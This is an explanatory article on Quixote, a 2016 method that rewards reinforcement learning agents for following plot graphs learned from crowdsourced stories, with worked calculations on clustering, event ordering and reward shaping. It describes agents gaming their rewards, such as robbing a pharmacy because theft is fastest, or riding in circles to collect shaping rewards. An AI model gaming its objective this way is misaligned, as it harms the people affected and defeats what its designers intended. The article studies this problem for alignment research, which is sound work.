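# Rewarding reinforcement learning agents for following plot graphs learned from human stories

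## The pharmacy errand and the idea of learning from stories

Quixote is a method for training artificial agents, such as robots or characters in a simulation, to behave acceptably by rewarding them for doing what people do in stories. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented it in February 2016 at a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Phoenix. People write short accounts of an everyday task, and software condenses these into a plot graph, a map of the steps they mention and the possible orders of those steps. The agent then practises the task in simulation and earns a reward for each step that moves the story along.

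The usual example is an errand. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), the Georgia Tech press release that announced the work, a robot has to pick up a prescription for someone as quickly as possible. It could rob the pharmacy and run, deal politely with the pharmacists, or wait in line. Without Quixote, the robot would learn to rob the pharmacy because that is the "fastest and cheapest" way to do the job. Quixote would reward it for waiting its turn and paying.

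The instruction in the example leads to a robbery nobody asked for because it leaves out something that a human running the errand would take for granted. According to the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017), Riedl said at a 2017 workshop that people are generally bad at saying exactly what they mean, and that a robot told to pick up medication will do only that, without paying.

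### Why the agent steals

The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) simulated the errand in Pharmacy World, a small town laid out on a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. A state is the condition of the town at one moment, including where the agent stands and whether it has money or a prescription. An action is a single move, such as stepping left, entering the bank or picking up an object. After each action the town enters a new state, which sometimes depends on chance (a medical examination fails to produce a prescription one time in four). The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number after each action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest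 expected total reward.

Researchers call a problem in this form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that how the agent reached its present state doesn't affect what happens next.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ times its full value. If γ is 1, waiting doesn't reduce a reward's value, but if γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away loses about two thirds of it.

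Harrison and Riedl train their agent with Q-learning, a standard procedure from around 1990. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, standing for the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of each correction. Over many thousands of attempts, these updates spread the effect of a reward at the end of the errand back to earlier states, one step at a time. During training the agent sometimes acts at random so that it tries routes it would otherwise miss. After training, its policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

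Suppose the agent is rewarded only when it reaches home with the medicine. To get the strong drug honestly in Pharmacy World, it has to be examined, get a prescription, withdraw money at the bank and ask the pharmacist for the drug. To steal it, the agent only has to walk in and pick it up. In an invented example, arriving home with the medicine is worth 100, stealing it takes 10 actions and buying it takes 20. With γ = 0.9, stealing is worth about 39 at the start and buying about 14. With γ = 1 and a penalty of 1 per action, the totals are 90 and 80. Stealing yields the higher return in both cases, although no term in the reward function refers to theft.

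The invented figures also show that the example, as usually told, omits a condition. An agent with γ = 1 and no penalty per action scores 100 whether it steals or buys the drug, so it has no reason to hurry. *Learning from Stories*, by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, describes a comparison agent trained under roughly these conditions. It earned reward only for bringing a drug home, γ was 1, and the paper mentions no penalty per step for it. Theft and purchase should tie for such an agent, and its choice would depend on details of training, such as which route it found first. Elsewhere, the paper includes the missing condition, stating that an agent will prefer to steal if each step carries a negative reward. The argument is therefore sound for a robot in a hurry, which is how Georgia Tech originally framed the errand.

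A designer could fix this by hand, adding a reward each for getting the prescription, withdrawing the money and paying. This is called reward shaping, which means giving extra rewards for intermediate steps to guide what the agent learns. Designers often shape rewards only to speed up learning, but here the goal is to change which route earns the most reward, so the amounts matter. In the example with a penalty of 1 per action, the rewards for honest steps have to add up to more than 10, or the agent still steals. The designer also has to think of the steps for every task. *Story Shaping*, a later paper by Peng, Cui and colleagues, including Riedl, describes the general difficulty as arising in tasks where people care how the agent achieves a result as well as whether it does.

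Quixote can be read as reward shaping in which stories supply the steps. People make their contribution before training starts, unlike in systems where a person praises or criticizes the agent as it learns.

### Why stories

Riedl and Harrison (2016) make the broadest claim for the method in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, a workshop paper with the same title as the press release. They define value alignment as the property of an agent that can only pursue goals beneficial to humans. Programmers cannot write out a full list of human values, so Riedl and Harrison argue that the agent has to learn them. They hypothesize that an artificial intelligence able to read and understand stories can learn the tacit values of the culture the stories come from.

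In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, a position paper from the same year, Riedl (2016) concedes that stories rarely state their values outright. He holds that protagonists enact the values of their culture, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world, and that a reader with enough understanding could infer those values from their actions.

For stories as plain as a trip to the pharmacy, the proposed mechanism is simpler. Riedl described it in a radio interview, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016). Ask people how one collects a prescription and they tell you what ought to happen. Their characters stand in line and are polite, and they don't steal. No teller has to condemn theft, because theft never comes up. (A mere habit of telling would leave the same trace as a moral conviction, which is one source of doubt about the value claim.)

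The interviewer, Ira Flatow, worried that a machine would learn from television that life was all shooting. Riedl replied that machine learning picks out the most prevalent patterns and that antiheroes are a small minority of everything a society has written. He said he would rather not hand-pick the stories, because the selection might accidentally reinforce some behaviour. He accepted that a robot for a different society would need that society's stories. His answer rests on the large assumption that a culture values what it repeats most often. It also concerns a system that did not exist. In the same interview, Riedl distinguished the long-term vision, in which a computer works out values from a whole culture's fiction, from the Quixote of 2016, which learned one task at a time from sentences as simple as "John walks to the bank." Georgia Tech also reported his view that the technique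 suited robots with a limited purpose and was a "primitive first step" towards general moral reasoning.

Riedl favors stories over written rules because, he says, humanity comes without a user manual, and writing one for a domain as complex as the real world is intractable. At the 2017 workshop he used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as an example. The laws forbid robots to harm people but don't clearly define harm, which might be physical, psychological or both. According to the National Academies, he also distinguished strong value alignment from weak. The strong standard would keep robots from ever harming humans, intentionally or not, and Riedl thought it nearly impossible. He found the weak standard more reasonable, which asks for systems that share people's values and act in conformity with them. Although he and Harrison had set out a standard very close to the strong one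 in their 2016 abstract, it seems fair to judge Quixote by the weak one.

The other alternative to stories is demonstration, in which the agent learns from a recording of a person performing the task. Harrison and colleagues raise two practical objections. Demonstrations usually take the form of complete runs through the agent's own environment, so the demonstrator has to know that environment beforehand. They also often require physical actions, which can be hard for elderly people or people with disabilities. In an interview for *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, a report by Atlanta's public radio station WABE, Harrison added that conveying values would take a great many demonstrations or corrections, while stories are plentiful. Riedl also points out that nobody needs training to tell a story, and that a story can put a character's thoughts into words, while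 a recording shows only movements.

Despite these advantages, the researchers acknowledge three problems with learning from stories. Storytellers skip steps that seem too obvious to mention, and they describe actions the agent cannot perform. What should happen next in a story may also depend on something that happened much earlier, which a Markov decision process does not allow unless the state records the past. Most of Quixote's design addresses these problems.

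### A space of acceptable behaviour

Researchers were already learning rewards from human examples before 2016. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in a 2000 paper, the researcher starts with examples of behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains them. If a driver always slows down near schools, the inferred function should reward slowing down there. Early versions needed complete policies or complete runs as examples. Later versions relaxed this requirement, and some also tolerated mistakes in the examples.

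Harrison and Riedl call their problem fundamentally different from inverse reinforcement learning. They treat the stories as defining a range of acceptable behaviour, and they want a reward function that keeps the agent within it. Suppose one storyteller gets the prescription at the clinic, another goes to the doctor's office, and a third settles for the weaker drug that needs no prescription. Inverse reinforcement learning would look for a reward function under which all of these choices make sense. Quixote only has to get the agent to do one of them, and the agent can choose whichever is easiest in the town it is in.

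Calling the two approaches "fundamentally" different is perhaps a little strong, since both turn human examples into a reward function and then train on it. They do differ in what counts as success, and the looser standard suits stories better. Strangers who describe the same errand will disagree in dozens of small ways, and there may be no single set of preferences behind their accounts. But the looser standard doesn't explain why paying is acceptable and theft isn't, so it offers little help when the agent meets a situation that no storyteller thought of.

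The agent is also free to depart from the stories, though it forgoes reward when it does. Harrison and Riedl count this freedom as a strength, because the agent can depart from the stories when that gets it to the goal more efficiently. But theft was attractive because it was efficient, so whether the agent pays for the medicine depends on the size of the rewards.

### The four papers of 2016

The work appeared in four papers with similar titles, and their claims differ. Two are from the AAAI workshops in Phoenix on 12 and 13 February. The ethics paper makes the claim about human values and presents the technical work as preliminary. AAAI's list of papers for the ethics workshop, *AI, Ethics, and Society*, includes it alongside papers on superintelligence and on morality for robots. *Towards Learning From Stories*, written for a workshop on symbiotic cognitive systems, uses the same Pharmacy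 World test case but concentrates on the training technique, with a plot graph that the researchers drew by hand. Its stated aim is "believable behavior", and it mentions sociocultural values only at the end, as something the technique might one day teach.

That second paper calls the technique "learning from stories". The name Quixote was already in the press release of 12 February, and the later papers use it. It comes from Cervantes' novel, whose hero reads tales of medieval knights, adopts their chivalrous values and sets out to live by them. Riedl told Science Friday that Quixote seemed a great name for the system because the character learns a set of values from a set of stories.

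The third paper, by Harrison, Siddhartha Banerjee and Riedl, appeared at a workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). It returns to Pharmacy World with a user study in which 83 people compared replays of different agents and judged which acted more like a human. The researchers also removed story events or matched them to the wrong actions to see whether the agent would go back to stealing.

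*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) appeared in October at AAAI's conference on interactive digital entertainment (AIIDE). It was the first Quixote experiment to train on stories from the public, using 60 accounts of a bank robbery written by paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The simulation, Robbery World, has a robber, a teller and the police, and the researchers wanted these characters to act out a robbery the way people expect one to go. They used the same reward procedure as in the pharmacy errand, this time to reward a character for holding up a bank.

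## Collecting stories and building the plot graph

Quixote builds plot graphs with a method from Scheherazade, an older Georgia Tech system that makes up stories and text games. Boyang Li built Scheherazade with Stephen Lee-Urban, Riedl and others while he was Riedl's doctoral student. Most story programs of the time relied on knowledge entered by experts. *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2012) mentions a model of restaurant behaviour with 87 rules and a game about a school prom with more than 5,000. It proposed paying strangers for short accounts of a situation and using software to work out what normally happens in it. *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl) presented Scheherazade as a way to create interactive fiction about any topic.

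Designers of interactive fiction already drew plot graphs by hand to control what a player could do next. *Crowdsourcing Open Interactive Narrative*, by Guzdial, Harrison and colleagues, gives the example of a vault that the player can open only after finding both the vault and its key. Scheherazade instead learns such rules from stories.

### What the storytellers write

The researchers post a job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Every worker gets the same situation, such as a date at a movie theater, and describes it from beginning to end in 10 to 20 sentences. Li (2015), in *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence*, his dissertation, lists the rules they have to follow, most of which make up for the weak language software of the time:

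- Each sentence describes one activity with one verb, so that the software can treat a sentence as a step.
- Characters go by name, never by pronoun, which spares the software from working out who "he" is. The researchers assign the names to roles by hand.
- Conditionals, compound sentences and direct speech are out, since they usually bring in a second verb.
- Verbs are in the past tense, because a parser can mistake a word like "purchase" for a noun.

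Workers don't always comply. The researchers correct small slips by hand, and they reject a story without pay if it breaks too many rules.

### From sentences to plot events

One teller writes that John handed Sally the prescription, and another writes that John gave it to her. The software has to recognise these as the same plot event without a list of possible events. It does this by clustering, which means grouping sentences by similarity.

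The software compares two sentences by first using a parser to break each into grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. It compares relations of the same type by looking up how close their words are in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. It then finds the best pairing of relations between the two sentences and averages their similarities, giving the most weight to words near the main verb. The similarity score also takes into account how far into its story each sentence comes, which helps to distinguish similar events, such as waiting in line at a movie theater for tickets and later for popcorn.

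The clustering algorithm, OPTICS, finds places where sentences lie close together. A sentence with enough near neighbours joins a group, and each group becomes a plot event. The software discards a sentence that is far from all the others as noise. OPTICS needs only a minimum group size, whereas the simpler algorithm that Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues had used in *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd* needed the number of groups in advance, so the system had to try several numbers.

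Li checked the result against groups he had made by hand. In the table, noise is the share of sentences that fit none of his groups. Precision is roughly the share of the software's sentence matches that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct matches that the software found.

| Situation | Stories | Plot events (by hand) | Noise | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food restaurant | 30 | 21 | 3% | 0.88 | 0.69 |
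| Pumping gas | 59 | 41 | 7% | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Buying medicine | 69 | 58 | 17% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Discovering an affair | 79 | 59 | 40% | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Making coffee | 36 | 35 | 42% | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Wedding proposal | 37 | 26 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.54 |

For the pharmacy, the software found only about half of the correct matches. Li reasonably argues that precision matters more, but missed matches also do harm because they can split one plot event into two, so that the graph seems to require the same step twice. Wrongly merged events can produce a loop in which each step has to come before the others.

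Li proposes correcting the groups in a second round of paid work. Workers remove sentences that don't belong in a group, then put them where they fit. In a preliminary trial on the bank robbery stories, this raised purity, the share of sentences that match their group's main event, from 72% to about 90%.

### Order, exclusion and optional events

Formally, a plot graph is a tuple

G = ⟨E, P, M, E_o, E_c⟩

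E is the set of plot events. P is a set of precedence relations, ordered pairs (a, b) meaning that a comes before b in every plot the graph allows, though not necessarily immediately before it. These relations cannot form a loop. M is a set of mutual exclusion relations, pairs of events that never occur in the same plot. E_o is the set of optional events, and E_c is the set of conditional events that depend on them.

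A precedence relation is also a requirement, since b cannot happen until a has. Suppose "order the medicine" precedes both "pay cash" and "swipe a card", and both of these precede "leave". John would then have to pay twice, in either order, before leaving. An exclusion between the two payments prevents this. Once John pays cash, the card payment drops out of the graph, and he can leave without swiping a card.

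To find the precedence relations, the software takes every pair of plot events and counts the stories that contain both. Call this number n, and let k be the number of stories in which a comes first. The confidence that a precedes b is

confidence = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = 1 to k − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. This is almost exactly the chance that n tosses of a fair coin give fewer than k heads. If the order of the two events were a matter of luck, a high value would be unusual. The software accepts the relation when the confidence exceeds a threshold, T_p, which Li and colleagues set at about 0.7. That is lenient, since scientists usually ask for 0.95 in a test of this kind. (The 2012 paper runs the sum to k, which can give a pair told equally often in both orders a confidence above one half each way. The dissertation's version avoids this.)

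One threshold rarely suits a whole graph, so the 2012 system starts with a strict one and then restores some of the rejected relations. It compares the number of steps between two events in the graph with the average number of sentences between them in the stories, and restores a relation if doing so brings the two numbers closer without creating a loop. A later method by Li gives every plot event a level and allows relations to run only from a lower level to a higher one, which prevents loops from the start. A solver then picks the set of relations with the greatest total weight, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. This method usually keeps more relations.

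For exclusion, the software looks at whether events appear in a story at all, regardless of order. It calculates their mutual information, which measures how much the presence of one event reveals about the presence of the other:

MI(a, b) = Σ p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

The sum covers four cases: both events present, both absent, only the first present, and only the second present. Two events count as mutually exclusive if MI exceeds a threshold, T_m, and the terms for the two cases with only one event present add up to more than zero. The second condition rules out events that always occur together, which also have high mutual information.

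Sometimes a pair passes both tests, so a has to come before b but also rules b out, and b could never happen. The software then makes a optional and b conditional, unless another event that excludes a provides a route to b. "Optional" means that a plot may skip the event without blocking later ones, not that few people mentioned it.

### Six stories worked through

Suppose six people describe buying medicine, with John as the customer and Sally as the pharmacist. The stories are invented and much shorter than real ones.

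| Story | Sentences |
|---|---|
| 1 | John handed Sally the prescription. John paid cash. Sally gave John the medicine. John left the pharmacy. |
| 2 | John gave Sally the prescription. Sally handed John the medicine. John paid in cash. John left. |
| 3 | John handed Sally the prescription. John swiped his card. Sally gave John the medicine. John left the store. |
| 4 | John held the door for an old man. John gave Sally the prescription. Sally gave John the medicine. John swiped his card. |
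| 5 | John showed Sally the prescription. John paid with cash. Sally gave John the medicine. John left. |
| 6 | John handed Sally the prescription. John swiped a card. Sally handed John the medicine. |

With a minimum group size of two, perfect clustering gives five plot events: handing over the prescription, paying cash, swiping a card, receiving the medicine and leaving. The sentence about the door has no match, so it is left out.

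The prescription comes before the medicine in all six stories. With n = 6 and k = 6, the confidence in this order is (6 + 15 + 20 + 15 + 6) / 64, or about 0.97, so the graph includes a precedence relation between them. Cash and medicine appear together in three stories, and the cash comes first in two of them. The confidence in that order is only 3/8, or 0.375, and the opposite order has lower confidence, so John may pay before or after he receives the medicine.

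Half the stories have only cash and the other half have only a card, so the mutual information between the two events is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. This is well above the T_m of 0.05 that Li used for his graph of a bank robbery, so by that standard the two payments count as mutually exclusive.

The same calculation also gives a wrong result for swiping a card and leaving. John leaves in all three cash stories but in only one of the card stories, because two tellers stopped before the exit. The mutual information between the two events is about 0.32, again well above 0.05, so the software would mark them as mutually exclusive, even though John pays by card and then leaves in story 3. The software infers exclusion from which events tellers mention together, so with few stories it can rule out a pair of events just because some tellers left one of them out.

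The requirement that John pay before leaving is just as fragile. He pays cash before leaving in three stories, which gives a confidence of 0.75 and just clears the threshold. If the teller of story 5 had also ended the story before John left, only two stories would have this order, and the confidence would be 0.5. Unless the repair step restored the missing relation, the graph would then allow John to take the medicine and leave without paying, even though he pays in all six stories.

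### How accurate the graphs are

Li and colleagues tested the order of events in the movie date graph by asking 144 workers which of two events was more likely to come first, with "can't tell" as a third option. They used 30 pairs that the graph placed directly one after the other and 29 that it left unordered. Workers agreed with the graph 53% of the time, and with a graph from Li's later method 57% of the time. Random answers would agree a third of the time.

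The average combines two very different rates. Where the graph gave an order, workers agreed with it 70% of the time, and every time when they were unanimous. Where it gave none, they agreed only 28% of the time (34% with the later method). Most of the graph's errors are therefore missing rules, which allow sequences that people would find odd. The wording of the question exaggerates the problem somewhat, because one order can be more likely even when both are acceptable.

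These figures also come from graphs that Li and colleagues built from sentences grouped by hand, assuming that a second round of paid work could make the clustering nearly perfect. The figures therefore exclude the clustering errors in the table above, and a fully automatic graph would presumably do worse.

Li didn't ask workers to judge exclusions or optional events directly, because these are hard to assess out of context, but he noticed that some exclusions were missing. In the movie graph, for example, "John drives to Sally's" and "pick Sally up" describe the same event, yet a plot can contain both. The indirect evidence is more favorable. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, the 2013 paper from which Harrison and Riedl take the technique, reports that stories generated from a learned graph were comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained people.

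### How many stories, from whom, and how strict a test

Li and colleagues suggested in their workshop paper that about 40 stories could be enough. In his dissertation, Li recommends 60 to 80 for a situation with 40 to 50 plot events. At 60 cents to a dollar per story, that is $36 to $80 per graph. More stories would help with rare events and accidental exclusions, but every new task needs its own collection.

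The tellers are anonymous and untrained. Li treats their stories as a consensus among members of a society, though they are a consensus only among the people who took the job. The choice of tellers therefore determines whose habits the graph records. Li suggests that people who know another culture could write about its customs, such as how to greet someone in Samoa. For unusual situations such as submarine accidents, the 2012 paper suggests asking experts.

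A low threshold for the precedence test accepts many relations, including accidental ones, and forces every plot into nearly the same sequence. If the threshold is too high, the graph omits real ordering requirements and, in Li's words, the variations become "too wild to make sense". Even with a reasonable threshold, Li's robbery graph, learned from 60 stories, allows more than a million plots, so nearly all of them are recombinations that no storyteller wrote.

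### What the graph leaves out

Scheherazade relies on important events being mentioned often, so rare events tend to drop out of the plot graph. Either they have too few mentions to form a group, or they share too few stories with other events to be ordered. At a threshold of 0.7, a pair of events has to appear in the same order in at least three stories. An event mentioned by four of 69 tellers will share only about two stories with an event mentioned by half of the tellers. Li and colleagues report that "Sally slaps John" dropped out of the movie date graph in this way.

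Losing the slap seems harmless enough, but holding the door for an old man would go the same way, and so would asking the pharmacist whether two medicines are safe together. A lone story in which John steals the medicine would also leave no trace. The filter works only on frequency and wording, so it can't separate a rare kindness from a rare crime. (Whether frequency says anything about value is a question for later.)

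Theft is also missing from the exclusions, so the graph does not ban it. An exclusion can only link two plot events, and stealing is not a plot event if nobody mentions it.

Plot graphs capture reasons less well than rare events. A teller would need a complex sentence to write that John paid because the medicine belonged to the store, and the instructions discourage complex sentences. Feelings are occasionally included. Li's robbery graph has "Sally is scared" and "Sally cries", but only as steps in the sequence, and nothing connects her fear to the gun or marks it as harm. Consequences are also recorded only as a sequence. In Li's sample pharmacy graph, the pharmacist can refuse to sell when the customer has no prescription, but the graph records only which comes first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their precedence relations reflect necessity and others just the usual order.

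Learning causes from the same stories would be difficult because storytellers leave out the obvious ones. In Li's early trials, people describing a restaurant visit mentioned finding a table or sitting down, but rarely both. He then used this pair in the instructions as an example of events to include, but this had limited effect.

### Why tellers have to agree

All of these counts depend on different people describing the same events. Guzdial and colleagues state that the quality of a plot graph depends on how many stories cover the same events. In their movie date example, some tellers began at home and others at the theater, so few stories covered the beginning. In the resulting graph, John can meet Sally at the theater and then still have to drive to her house.

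Tellers don't have to agree on everything. About half of the fast food stories described walking in, and the rest described using the drive-through. Early versions of the system mixed the two, so John could drive up to the window and also sit down inside. Exclusion relations can keep such alternatives apart if enough people tell each one. The method can't handle a topic on which nearly everyone tells a different story.

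Li's figures only partly fit this. Half the sentences about wedding proposals matched no common event, as one might expect for a personal occasion, but so did 42% of the sentences about making coffee. Li points out that these two collections were among the smallest, which probably explains some of the noise. It can't explain all of it, since the stories about an affair formed the largest collection and were still 40% noise. Agreement also seems to be necessary but not sufficient, since the stories about pumping gas had little noise and still clustered poorly.

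Buying medicine is a fairly favourable topic by these standards, and Li had 69 stories about it by 2015. Li found 58 plot events in those stories, but the graph that Harrison and Riedl drew by hand for Pharmacy World has only 13. Nine of the 13 correspond to actions the agent can take in the simulation, and the other four record whether a medical examination produced a prescription.

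## Turning the plot graph into a reward

A plot graph separates acceptable sequences of events from all others, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward after every action. To get one, Quixote lists the plots that the graph allows, merges them into a tree, and rewards the agent for moving down it.

### Merging plots into a tree

Harrison and colleagues build the trajectory tree by adding one plot at a time. The software starts at the root, which represents an errand before anything has happened, and reads the plot's first event. If the root has no child for that event, the software adds one. It then moves to that child and repeats the process for each later event. Plots that begin with the same events share a path until they differ, then stay on separate branches.

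Take three short invented plots:

- Get a prescription, withdraw money, buy the strong drug, go home.
- Withdraw money, get a prescription, buy the strong drug, go home.
- Withdraw money, buy the weak drug, go home.

The plot that starts with the prescription adds four nodes below the root. The plot that starts with the money and ends with the strong drug has a different opening event, so it adds another four. The weak-drug plot reuses the "withdraw money" node and adds only two. With the root, the tree has 11 nodes. "Go home" appears at three of them because each plot reaches it through different events, and Harrison and Riedl describe each node as encoding a unique story up to that point.

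The agent's place in the tree then becomes part of its state. If s is the condition of the town and u is the current node, the agent learns a value Q(s, u, a) for each action a in every pair (s, u). When an action carries out an event that is a child of u, the agent earns the reward for that event and moves to the child. Any other action leaves the agent at u, even if it carries out an event from elsewhere in the tree. At the root of the example tree, buying the weak drug brings no progress, because the root has children only for the prescription and the money.

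An event that takes one sentence in a story may take the agent twenty moves across town, and the agent learns those moves through reinforcement learning. Harrison and colleagues describe this as a series of small problems, each of which is to find the best way from the current node to one of its children. This description is useful but slightly too simple, because Q-learning maximises the total reward for the rest of the errand. The agent may therefore pass up the nearest child for a branch that gives more reward later.

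### Why the agent needs a memory

Including the tree in the agent's state lets it act on events from earlier in the story. Suppose an examination at the clinic has failed. A sensible plot continues at the doctor's office. But a failed examination leaves the agent holding nothing, so unless the simulation records the failure, the town looks the same as before. A policy based only on the town would request another examination at the clinic. With the tree, the agent is at a different node after the failure and can learn a different action there.

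The tree also stops the agent from collecting the same reward forever. Stories often include events that an agent can repeat, such as entering a building. Suppose the agent received a reward of 10 every time it entered the bank and -1 every time it left. Without discounting, each round trip would add 9 to the total, and the agent would do best by never finishing the errand. A discount factor of 0.9 would limit the total to about 48, still much more than the agent could get by buying the medicine and going home.

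This happened in a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

In Quixote, an agent that enters the bank moves to a node further down the tree. It earns nothing more for leaving and entering again, unless some plot includes a second visit at that stage. No action moves the agent back up the tree, so on one errand it can earn at most the sum of the event rewards along one path.

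A list of completed events would stop the loop just as well. The tree also records their order, which takes a lot more computing resources.

### The reward rule

Let b be the base value and w(e) the importance of event e, meaning the share of stories in which it occurs. The reward for an action is

r = b × w(e) if the action advances the plot to event e

r = −1 otherwise

For Pharmacy World, Harrison and Riedl set b to 10 and γ to 1, so an event that appears in every story earns 10 and one that appears in a quarter of them earns 2.5. They reason that storytellers will mention an event more often if it matters more to the outcome. They chose 10 only because it produced acceptable policies in this simulation. They expect that other simulations will need other values, which the designer has to find, and they leave setting b automatically to future work.

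The weights in the pharmacy study also don't quite match the definition. Harrison and Riedl drew the graph by hand and generated the stories from it, so an event's importance was presumably its share of the generated plots, which can differ a lot from its share of the stories people tell. Suppose half of people's stories include the clinic and half the doctor, and the graph allows three further events in any order after the clinic but only one order after the doctor. The graph then generates six plots with the clinic and one with the doctor, so their weights would be 6/7 and 1/7 instead of 1/2 each.

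In Robbery World, Harrison and colleagues set b to 2 and γ to 0.9. They weighted each reward by how similar the event's wording was to the action's label, as a measure of confidence that the action matched the event. The rule doesn't include event importance, so the only 2016 experiment with stories from the public didn't test whether importance is a good weight.

### At the pharmacy counter

In this example, an agent has reached the pharmacy with its money and prescription. The next events in the tree are buying the drug and then going home. All weights are 1, and the trip home takes one action whether the agent has bought the drug or stolen it. Only an agent that buys the drug has to request it first, and the request is not a plot event here, so it brings a penalty of 1.

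| Action | Buying | Stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Request the drug | −1 | not needed |
| Buy it or pick it up | +10 | −1 |
| Go home | +10 | −1 |
| Total | 19 | −2 |

The thief gets −1 for going home because that event is a child of the purchase in the tree, so arriving home without buying does not advance the plot. The thief therefore skips only one event but loses the rewards for two. If the agent got 10 for going home either way, the thief would total 9 and buying would still score higher, but by 10 instead of 21.

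In this small case the exact weights hardly matter. Buying beats stealing whenever the two events earn anything at all, because each replaces a charge of 1 with a positive reward. The weights start to matter when the honest route is longer. Each extra step that earns nothing lowers the 19 by 1, so buying stays ahead for up to 20 extra steps. If both events had a weight of only 0.1, it would stay ahead for two. (If the purchase is missing from the tree altogether, the agent goes back to stealing.)

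The reward rule contains no specific penalty for theft. Picking up the drug without paying reduces the reward by 1, the same as stepping left. The agent leaves the drug alone because a different action earns more reward, and it would steal wherever that was no longer true.

### The pull towards longer plots

If every event earns a reward, a plot with more events can earn more. Without discounting, an extra event with weight w adds 10w to the total reward, and each unrewarded step taken to reach it subtracts 1. The agent therefore gains from a detour if it takes fewer than 10w such steps. For an event that every teller mentions, that allows up to nine steps. An event that a tenth of tellers mention is worth including only if it needs no extra steps.

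In the tree of three plots above, both strong-drug plots have four events and the weak-drug plot has three. With all weights at 1, the agent will get a prescription as long as this takes fewer than ten extra unrewarded steps. Favoring longer plots does no harm here, and the user may want a thorough errand.

The reward does more damage when the plot graph contains mistakes. If the software misses the exclusion between paying cash and swiping a card, some plots contain both payments. If half the tellers mention each, the second payment is worth 5, and an agent that could pay twice would do so. Similarly, if a clustering error splits handing over the prescription into two events, the agent has a reason to do it twice. A person reading the graph might notice such errors and ignore them, but the agent is rewarded for acting on them.

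Discounting weakens the pull, because an extra event delays every reward that comes after it. Suppose that n events worth 10 each would follow directly, one per action, and γ is 0.9. Their total value is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1, and a delay of one step costs a tenth of that. The extra event is worth including only if

w > 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The threshold is 0.19 with two events remaining and about 0.65 with ten. An event that half the tellers mention would therefore attract the agent near the end of a plot but not near the beginning, which is odd for a rule meant to reflect how much events matter.

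The agent's choice among acceptable plots therefore depends on how many events each plot contains, how finely the graph divides those events, and which plot is easiest to carry out in the agent's town.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers who shape rewards only to speed up learning want the agent to learn the behaviour it would have learned without shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when this is possible.

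They assign each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which the designer can choose freely. It might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, adding F to the rewards of a Markov decision process leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential, though a bad potential may slow learning. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the condition is also necessary, in the sense that any other kind of added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

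The proof is short. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest total the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the equation

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γ × Φ(s′) inside the brackets, gives the same equation for a process with reward r + F, in which the best values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) depends only on the state, subtracting it changes the value of every action there by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions and the best choice stay the same.

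The theorem also explains why the bicycle agent rides in circles. In Klassen's undiscounted version of the problem, the agent earns 3 for each step towards the goal. If this reward were a difference of potentials, the agent would also lose 3 for each step away, and a full circle would earn it nothing overall. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that lack this form.

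### What happens at the end of an episode

Over an errand of N actions, the shaping rewards largely cancel, since each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

total extra reward = γᴺ × Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence its starting state, so Φ(s₀) doesn't affect its choices. The other term goes to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. But an errand does end, and its final state depends on the agent's actions, so that term can affect the agent's choices.

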